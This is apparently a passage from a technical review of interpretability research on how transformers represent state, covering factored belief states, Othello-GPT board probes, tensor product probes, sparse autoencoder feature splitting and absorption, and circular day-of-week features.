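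The main network was a four-layer transformer with a residual stream 120 numbers wide, trained on sequences of eight tokens. After training, linear regression could recover the belief about each of the five processes from its activations. To find out how many dimensions the network used, Shai and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. About 100 directions accounted for 95% of the variance at the start of training, and 11 did at the end. By this measure, the factored representation would need 10 directions and the joint one 135.

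A 120-dimensional network is too small for the full joint representation, so this result alone can't show that a network with enough room would still factor. Shai and colleagues also trained wider networks, up to 480 dimensions, and these still used far fewer dimensions than the joint representation requires. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

They used two tests to check whether the five beliefs occupied separate subspaces. Both used data in which the sub-tokens of four processes were fixed and only the fifth varied, which isolates the activity due to that process. In the first test, the dimensions used by each process added up to 14, while their combined activity used 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions. Even equal numbers wouldn't show that the subspaces were orthogonal, since two lines only 10 degrees apart also span two dimensions.

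The second test measured the angles between subspaces directly. The overlap of two subspaces is the average of cos²θ over the angles θ between them, so it is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the two strongest directions of each process. Those two directions held most of the information about each belief, so the network stored the main part of each belief in nearly orthogonal subspaces, with some overlap in weaker directions.

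In a further experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, with the sub-tokens of earlier processes affecting the behaviour of later ones. The trained transformer again needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, even though the processes were now only conditionally independent.

Recurrent networks also tended to factor, though less sharply. A simple RNN with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them by the same measure, and one with 64 used about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, spread its activity over more dimensions, even when it had only 32. An RNN with 256 dimensions had enough for the joint representation, but its activity was still much closer to the factored prediction.

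### Factoring first and expanding later

Shai and colleagues added noise to see what happens when separate beliefs are not enough. With probability ε, they replaced the correct token with a different one chosen at random. If one sub-token is very unlikely given the history of its process, this suggests that the whole token was replaced, so the other four sub-tokens become less reliable too. The best update for one process therefore depends on the beliefs about the others, and keeping only separate beliefs loses information.

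The experiments covered noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the number of dimensions fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, the final representation differed only slightly from the noiseless one. At 10% and above, the network gradually used more dimensions as training continued, presumably to recover some of the correlations it had missed. Even at 50% noise, the spread of activity ended closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

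Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, a tendency to find factored solutions even when others would predict better. Another possible explanation is that training learns separate beliefs first because they initially provide most of the improvement in prediction, and learns correlations later because they help less. The two explanations are compatible, but under the second, the order of learning depends on the data as well as the network.

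The evidence for early factoring with noise also comes mainly from the number of dimensions, but a network that has learned very little can also use few dimensions. Even without noise, the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the factored representation needs. To show that a noisy network passes through a factored stage, we would also need to know that the ten or so dimensions it uses at that point contain the five separate beliefs.

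Separate beliefs can be a good approximation even when they lose information at every step. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) showed that errors in a belief state shrink exponentially as a process evolves, so the total error from repeated approximations can stay bounded. They later described their approximate belief state as a set of independent factors (Boyen and Koller, 1999). The errors shrink because random changes gradually make the past less relevant. In the example of the two agreeing bits, the bits never change, so the lost bit of information stays relevant until later tokens reveal both values. A language model may face both situations, since the topic of a conversation drifts but a fact in a detective story can matter hundreds of pages later.

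### How far the result extends

Each token specified exactly one sub-token for every process, which made factoring easier than it would be in ordinary text, where most words don't divide neatly into one symbol for the topic, another for the grammar and so on. The network still had to learn the separation from the data. After training, the table that converts tokens into vectors had about 12 substantial dimensions, which matches two for each three-valued sub-token and three for each four-valued one. The network had therefore separated the sub-tokens before its first layer processed any context.

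The same design favours factoring at the output. Without noise, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms:

log P(x) = log P₁(z₁) + … + log P₅(z₅)

A transformer's final step computes a score for each token by adding up contributions from different directions in the residual stream, so it can use separate information about each process almost directly. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements just before this step, so the factoring they observed might partly reflect the form of the output. A process whose token probabilities depend on several factors at once would be a harder test.

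Another limitation, which Shai and colleagues acknowledge, is that each belief in these processes corresponds exactly to a set of probabilities for the next sub-token. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a network that tracks beliefs about hidden states from one that only prepares the next prediction. Balcells and colleagues could make this distinction for three of their four families of HMMs, but not for Mess3, whose belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent.

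Finally, five factors fit easily into the network's 120 dimensions without overlapping. A language model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide could fit at most 2,048 two-dimensional factors at right angles. If it tracks more, it must use superposition, and their updates may interfere even if the underlying variables are conditionally independent. The experiment is strong evidence that transformers can discover separate variables and tend to do so in favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of how separate a general language model's variables are.

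### Factors that influence each other

The closest follow-up, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), removes one of these restrictions. Ehrlich and colleagues study agents whose outputs become one another's inputs, which creates the feedback loops that Boyd and colleagues' method for splitting transducers excludes. They prove that if beliefs about the agents start out uncorrelated and every agent's output is visible, the beliefs stay separate.

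They also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in feedback. Like the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, this result guarantees that a decomposition exists but not that it is small. Its size depends on how much memory the agents need. A process may also have several factored descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will use.

In a transformer trained on two interacting agents, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal prediction for the edited beliefs. So for this process, the beliefs were conditionally independent and could also be changed separately. Such edits did not work reliably for some other processes, even though the same theory applied.

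To test how the reduction in dimensions grows with the number of agents, Ehrlich and colleagues used a version of the game "telephone", in which each agent passes its output to the next. With five agents, the joint belief varies in 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs in 40. Capturing 95% of the joint belief's variance takes 124 dimensions. By the same measure, the networks stayed within one dimension of what separate beliefs require for three, four and five agents. This measure can't count features in superposition, so it supports the claim of separate beliefs only together with the probes and interventions.

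In another set of processes, hiding one agent's outputs removed much of the advantage. The beliefs fit into 8 dimensions when both agents were visible. When either agent's tokens were hidden, the remaining stream looked simpler, but predicting it required a joint belief with about 22 dimensions. The trained networks also used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, rising from 16 to 27 on average. Ordinary text is more like the case with hidden tokens, because it leaves out much of what its authors and characters know and do. A model that reads only the text may therefore have to track how the people and events behind it are correlated, even if they would be easy to track separately with full information.

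## A board game model whose state is 64 squares

In the board game Othello, unlike in ordinary text, the moves played so far determine the whole position, so we know exactly which state a model should track. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn.

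Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each playable square. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. One version, the synthetic model, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another learned from about 112,000 games between championship players.

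The synthetic model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Each square is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^64 boards, or about 3.4 × 10^30. The true number is smaller because the four centre squares are never empty, which alone lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^29. A single automaton with one state for each distinguishable board would be impractically large, while a list of 64 squares with three possible values each has only 192 entries.

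### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but these were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. They then trained nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer. At the best layer, these were wrong on 1.7% of squares for the synthetic model and 9.4% for the championship model.

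*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the model, might have worked out the board, because a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own. But the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong when applied to an untrained network, so it couldn't accurately reconstruct the board from just any record of the moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed most of the doubt by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes on the synthetic model rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Translating "mine" into "black" means reversing the answer on every second move, which a linear probe can't do but a small network can.

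The new labels also fit the definition of a state better. The tokens name squares, not colours, so swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the same continuations legal. Someone who looked only for black and white discs would have concluded that the model had no linear variables for the board.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations h at every layer:

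h′ = h + αw

Here w is the probe's direction for the new value of a square, and α sets the strength of the change. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. When they changed a disc's colour, errors averaged 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they removed a disc, errors averaged 0.02, compared with 2.73.

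A probe that chooses among three values uses only the differences between their scores, so two dimensions per square are enough. The whole board needs at most 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so the model can store it without superposition. This makes Othello an easier case than natural language.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, also checked whether the model has more than one copy of each square's state. They removed a square's two dimensions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe for that square, which did no better than chance. The model therefore appears to have only one linear copy of each variable at that layer.

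### Squares and values as separate parts

Ordinary linear probes learn each of the 192 directions separately, so a list of the directions doesn't show how they are related. For example, "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" concern the same square, and "D3 is mine" and "E6 is mine" assign the same value. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests whether the directions can be built from shared parts.

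They used tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to bind symbols together. Each square s has a "role" vector rₛ, and each value c (mine, yours or empty) has a "filler" vector f_c. The product r ⊗ f is a table of all the products of an entry of r with an entry of f. The table for a whole board is the sum over its squares:

B = r₁ ⊗ f(1) + r₂ ⊗ f(2) + … + r₆₄ ⊗ f(64)

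where f(s) is the filler for the current value of square s. To find out what is on a square, we multiply this binding matrix by the square's role vector and by each filler in turn:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying by rₛ removes every other square's contribution and leaves f(s). The score then measures how well f(s) matches each filler. If the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are squares, they can't all be at right angles, so the other squares slightly affect the score.

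The tensor product probe learns the role vectors, the fillers and a linear map M that turns the model's activations into B. With 52 dimensions for roles and two for fillers, it reached 99% accuracy, the same as separate linear probes. It has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

parameters, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the linear probes. Much of this saving has nothing to do with shared structure, since linear probes with two dimensions per square instead of three would need only 65,536 parameters.

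Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with a standard method that ignores squares and values. The compressed probes were only 85% accurate with about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because they trained it at its reduced size but compressed the linear probes after training.

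The parts can also be used for interventions. To change square s from one value to another, Lee and colleagues added

ΔB = rₛ ⊗ (f_new − f_old)

to the binding matrix and translated the change back into the model's activations. For several squares, they added the changes together. The model's predictions then matched the legal moves on the new board with almost no errors, even after several simultaneous changes. But they tried many combinations of strengths for each test position, so the result shows that suitable strengths exist, not that one setting works everywhere. Adding ordinary probe directions worked about as well.

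The arrangement of the role vectors gives better evidence of structure in the model itself. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, although the training data includes no explicit information about which squares are adjacent. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their role vectors. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, this distance explained only 24%.

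These results suggest that the 64 variables share a set of values and that related squares have related representations, so a description can define "mine", "yours" and "empty" once and reuse them on every square. The binding vectors in language models suggested a similar separation between objects and their properties.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products. With 64 dimensions for roles, their probe can reproduce any set of separate linear probes for the squares, so its success at that size is no evidence of shared structure. They also had to specify the squares and values in advance, which researchers can do for a board game but usually not for natural language.

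### Separate readout and coupled updates

Each square can be changed separately, but the squares are not conditionally independent. Suppose a player puts a disc on A4 and the opponent has a disc on B4. B4 changes colour only if the line beyond it, starting at C4, has zero or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. An exact rule for B4 must therefore refer to other squares, and one move can change several squares at once.

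Despite this coupling, the factored description of Othello stays small because each token selects only a few interactions. A square in the centre shares a line with 27 others, so a rule with a row for every combination of their values and its own would need 3^28 rows, or about 2 × 10^13. But the token gives the new disc's position, so only the squares on one line matter, at most seven of them. A table with an entry for every move, every disc it might flip and every combination of values on the line between them and beyond needs about 700,000 entries to cover all the flips in the game. A short rule for scanning a line can replace that table.

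The choice of variables also changes the rules for updating them. In the coding that Nanda and colleagues found, most discs switch between "mine" and "yours" after every move, because the turn passes to the other player. A disc that changes colour is "yours" both before and after the move.

The same variables can also follow different update rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games that share a board but not all their rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in these other games nearly as well as probes trained on the games themselves. Finding the 64 variables is therefore not enough to determine how a move changes them.

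With only eight layers, Othello-GPT can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues found directions that mark the discs flipped by the latest move, which looks like part of a step-by-step update, but they didn't find a complete procedure. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

Singh and colleagues looked for simpler rules in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers. They trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the values of the squares, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. They limited each tree to four yes/no tests in a row. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

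Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square next to one of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own behind it. Others help to compute the board. For example, one early neuron is active if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, but the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owns the discs, so other neurons correct its mistakes.

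Singh and colleagues tested whether the rules matter by switching off the neurons that matched one pattern making a particular move legal. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons behave as their rules predict, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the model must have other ways of detecting that it was legal. The trees also miss rules with many conditions and mechanisms spread over many neurons.

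### Whether equal boards lead to equal predictions

Probes start from activations, but a state is defined by behaviour. Vafa and colleagues turned this definition into two tests. In the compression test, they took two move sequences that lead to the same board and sampled continuations from the model after the first. The model fails on a pair if it gives any move in these continuations a probability of 1% or less after the second sequence. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass.

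The distinction test takes two move sequences that lead to different boards and finds the shortest continuations allowed after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
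|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model behaves almost exactly as if the board were its state. However, the compression test used only boards that came up in at least two of 1,000 random games, which favours early positions, and later ones may be harder. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the synthetic model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, even though its most likely move is almost always legal.

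The championship model's score of 0.00 can be partly explained without assuming a flaw in the model. The model predicts what people will play, and two routes to the same board may show different things about the players' skill or style. A good predictor could reasonably give the same move different probabilities depending on the route.

But this explanation can't account for a second experiment by Vafa and colleagues. They let each model play out games and replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With no replacements, both models produced only legal games. The championship model completed 66% of games legally when 1% of moves were random, and only 5% when 10% were random. The synthetic model completed at least 97% of games legally, even when half the moves were random.

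Testing models on two moves in a row also reveals errors that single-move tests miss. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model from scratch on the same two collections of games. On championship games, the models' error rates were 4–6% when they predicted one move and 22–28% when they predicted two in a row. After training on all the synthetic games, the rates were below 0.1% and 3–6%. The two collections differ in both size and kind of play, so comparing these results doesn't show how much each difference affects the error rates.

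### Whether the model uses the board on new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trained model relies on the board when it learns something new. The paper's inductive bias probe gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on 100 examples. The researchers repeated this with 100 different datasets and compared the fine-tuned models' predictions on other move sequences. If the model generalises from the board, it should always predict the same label for two sequences that reach the same board, and often predict different labels for sequences that reach different boards.

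Both properties were scored from 0 for uninformative predictions to 1 for perfect ones. A transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The training therefore did not improve the first score, and it lowered the second.

The decline is weaker evidence against a factored board than it seems. All the test sequences came from different orderings of one ten-move opening, so many of the boards share most of their squares. A model that represents boards square by square tends to treat similar boards alike, while random labels don't reflect that similarity. The first score is more troubling, because a model that used only the board would give the same answer after every sequence of moves that leads to the same board.

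Further tests suggested that the models group boards more coarsely, by which moves are legal. The fine-tuned models gave more similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. A model trained to output the board itself often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one.

Yet training on Othello helped a great deal with some new tasks. After fine-tuning to predict whether black or white had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% without the Othello training. The answer is simple to compute from the squares, since each disc adds to one side's total. Random labels for whole boards can't be computed this way and amount to a table with an entry for each joint state of the squares.

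### How a readable board and inconsistent behaviour can coexist

Finding the board in the activations with a probe doesn't show whether they also contain other information that affects the output. The board needs at most 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, which leaves room for information about the order of the moves. Later layers can use that information even if the probe doesn't detect it. Even if a model learns to disregard move order on its original task, fine-tuning on 100 examples of a new task could make move order affect its output again.

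The taxi models are the clearest example of near-perfect decoding without a coherent state. A linear probe recovered the current intersection 99% of the time from a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan, but the transformer's compression score was only 0.50. Cao and colleagues interpret the championship Othello results the same way, but the evidence there is less clear because even the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares, or about six per board.

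Per-variable accuracy can make the joint state look more reliable than it is. If errors on different squares were independent, 99% accuracy on each square would give a completely correct board only about 53% of the time (0.99^64). At 99.6% accuracy the figure would be 77%, and at 90.6% it would be 0.2%. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figures may differ, but even one wrong square can make a behavioural test fail if the test depends on that square.

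A model can often predict legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes settled on the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed the predictions correctly in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

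Sixty-four variables therefore come close to a complete state for the synthetic model's legal moves, at least in early positions. A description of the championship model would also need variables for how the game reached the current board, and the published tests don't show how many.

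## Whether learned dictionaries recover small, separate variables

There is no known list of variables for natural language like the 64 squares of an Othello board, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can suggest candidates. The argument for small variables requires that a latent, or a small group of latents, represent a single variable such as the topic, rather than the topic combined with other things.

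### Latents for one token in one context

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Many latents were easy to interpret, but a surprising number responded to one token in one kind of text. One was active mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

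Suppose there are 10 possible tokens and 10 possible contexts. A dictionary with one latent per token and one per context needs 20 entries, while a dictionary with one latent per combination needs 100. Adding a third property with 10 values raises these counts to 30 and 1,000. The dictionary of combinations needs an entry for every joint state, so it has the same state explosion as a single automaton.

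One possible explanation is that the model keeps token and context separate, but the SAE's sparsity penalty favours combinations. Suppose the model stores "the" and "physics" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and every direction in the dictionary has length 1. Two separate latents rebuild the sum with a total strength of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. With room for all 100 combinations, the SAE can lower its penalty by 29% even if the model never combines the two features. If this explanation is right, a better training method might recover the 20 separate entries.

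The other explanation is that the model itself represents the combinations because it would predict less accurately without them. If "the" and "physics" each only add their own scores to the possible next tokens, a physics context multiplies the odds of "Lagrangian" against "table" by the same factor after every token. But a physics context makes "Lagrangian" much more likely after "the" and hardly more likely after "very". A feature for "the" in a physics context can add the missing adjustment to the scores.

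Bricken and colleagues think this second explanation is at least partly right. Their finer latents make more specific predictions, such as "quotient" and "subgroup" after "the" in abstract algebra. However, a latent that merely merged two separate features would also combine their effects, so these predictions don't settle the question. It may also matter that the model has only one layer, because its feed-forward part is the last place to compute a combination before the output. In the middle of a deeper model, later layers could still combine separate features.

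Even if the model computes all 100 combinations of token and context, they needn't all be part of its state. "The" is just the token it has read, while the physics context persists, so only the context needs a rule that carries it forward. But the context has no latent of its own, so reading it requires knowing which ten latents share it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to treat such latents as one family, indexed by token and context.

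### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents for a given subject can also grow with the size of the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes readable text. With 16,384, they found many more.

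The finer latents can reflect real differences in the model's predictions. For example, the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is unlikely to be followed by another. The digit latent therefore promotes digits as the next token less than the letter latent does.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where several narrow latents together activate on roughly the same inputs as one broad latent, with little overlap between them. We can then recover the broad variable by checking whether any of the narrow latents is active. Bricken and colleagues found that real dictionaries depart from this ideal, since latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

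Absorption is more of a problem because it leaves gaps in a general latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent responds to that name. David Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, explained why training favours absorption. Suppose the model represents an ordinary female name as w₁ and "Lily" as w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are at right angles. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct these vectors exactly.

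| Name in the text | Penalty with latents for "female name" and "Lily" | Penalty if the "Lily" latent also covers "female name" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 1 |
| Lily | 2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so training favours it. An SAE can learn it by using one direction to detect a feature and another to reconstruct it. The general latent can detect with w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 for Mary and 0 for Lily, and still reconstruct with w₁.

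This general latent would behave oddly as a state variable, because it switches off when a story moves from Mary to Lily, even though the current character's name is still female. Its update rule would have to depend on the "Lily" latent and every other exception, which adds coupling that may not exist in the model. Grouping the general latent with its exceptions would remove the problem, but that requires finding the exceptions first.

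Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates come from comparing latents with trained probes rather than with the model's own units. If the model has a direction for "female name other than Lily", a latent that matches it describes the model correctly, while a probe for all female names doesn't.

Proposed remedies include *Tree SAE*, which trains latents to form a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026), which penalizes spreading one feature over several latents. Such methods help if the combinations come from the SAE's training, but they could hide real structure if the model itself uses those combinations.

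### Different dictionaries for the same model

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary, while others added information it lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

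To see whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second SAE described each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents on average. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time.

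These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the "Einstein" latent may contain information that its parts lack. Other famous scientists were German too, and a model has to distinguish Einstein from them to give facts specific to him. The experiment is good evidence that latents share parts, but weaker evidence that the parts could replace the latents.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the shared portion is often below half, though latents that activate often and have clear meanings tend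 to be more stable.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unstable latents contribute. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

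Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

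The unstable latents pointed in different directions in each run, but together they spanned similar subspaces, so their directions were not random. The SAEs may therefore have learned different axes for the same subspace. If so, the subspace is a better candidate for a state variable than any of its latents.

### Days of the week on a circle

A variable with several values may need a subspace of more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features and defined a test for whether one splits into smaller parts. Their test allows us to rotate and shift the feature f before dividing its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice satisfies either of these conditions:

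- The groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might come close to this.
- The feature is a mixture of cases in which a and b are never active together. Breeds of dog might work this way if each breed has its own direction.

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations:

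S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band where some combination of the coordinates is close to zero. A feature that can't be split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Seven equally common days, evenly spaced around a circle, have both properties. However we rotate the circle, one coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other, and a narrow band can hold only two of the seven points. If each day had its own direction instead, a narrow band could hold six of the seven, because the other six days all have a value of zero along any one day's direction.

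An SAE tends to cover such a circle with many latents. Two latents could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active. If each part of the circle has its own latent, fewer can be active at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions and applied their test to each group. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

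The researchers then asked two larger models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's point and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had a circle for the days but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, which is about chance. A model can therefore represent a variable without being able to update it as a task requires.

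Representing the days of the week as a circle is a problem for the idea that every feature is a single direction, but it fits the argument for small variables. The circle is one variable with seven values, and adding a day moves it one step. Because seven is prime, this counter can't be split into smaller counters. However, Engels and colleagues test for statistical independence in the data, which doesn't guarantee separate update rules.

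Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle is less continuous than it looks. When they moved activations in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the general effect of the preceding words.

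Engels and colleagues suggested that points between two days might represent the time of day, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle of days. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

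This is close to a factored description, with a seven-valued variable for the day and a nearly orthogonal one for the time. The experiment changed the day without affecting the time, but it didn't test whether changing the time affects the day. Days of the week are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous property such as colour.

### A search for belief states in Gemma

Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the uncertainty grew, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on the line between the centre and one of the two days. If the model stored a belief state in this plane, activations for even odds should lie halfway between the two days.

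Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B. A belief about three hidden states can be represented as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the interior represents mixtures. Levinson took a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents from layer 20 and grouped latents whose directions lay in the same low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then fitted a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, to each group's activity.

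Levinson first checked the method on a small transformer trained on a combination of five processes, much like the five-factor experiment of Shai and colleagues. The method found a separate group of latents for each process, even though the processes' representations overlapped. The groups predicted the correct beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. These figures come from the best of many settings, which can't be chosen the same way for a real model because nobody knows the correct beliefs.

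In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 latents each. But a triangle can also appear if each latent covers a different kind of text and the model tracks no mixture. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. The test used 50 tokens, with separate samples from near the corners and from the interior. As controls, Levinson ran the same tests on three random groups of latents that had also passed the search for shapes.

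| Sample | Candidate groups that passed | Random groups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the corners | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Interior | 4 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Either sample | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 |

The caption of Levinson's results table mentions a random group that passes on interior samples, but the table gives all three random groups a p-value of 1.00 on those samples, and according to the main text none passed.

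Three random groups are too few for a strong comparison. If 5 of the 16 groups were going to pass and real groups were no more likely to pass than random ones, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. The random groups were also larger on average, with 17 to 51 latents, which gives the best single latent a better chance of winning. Specifying a position in a triangle takes two independent numbers, while a latent supplies only one, so passing the test suggests that a group carries information in more than one dimension, though that information may not be a belief.

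Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention. It has six latents, and its corners seem to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. When Levinson pushed activations towards a corner, a second language model judged that the continuation matched that corner 42% of the time. This was the highest score of any group, but the random groups scored between 15% and 36%.

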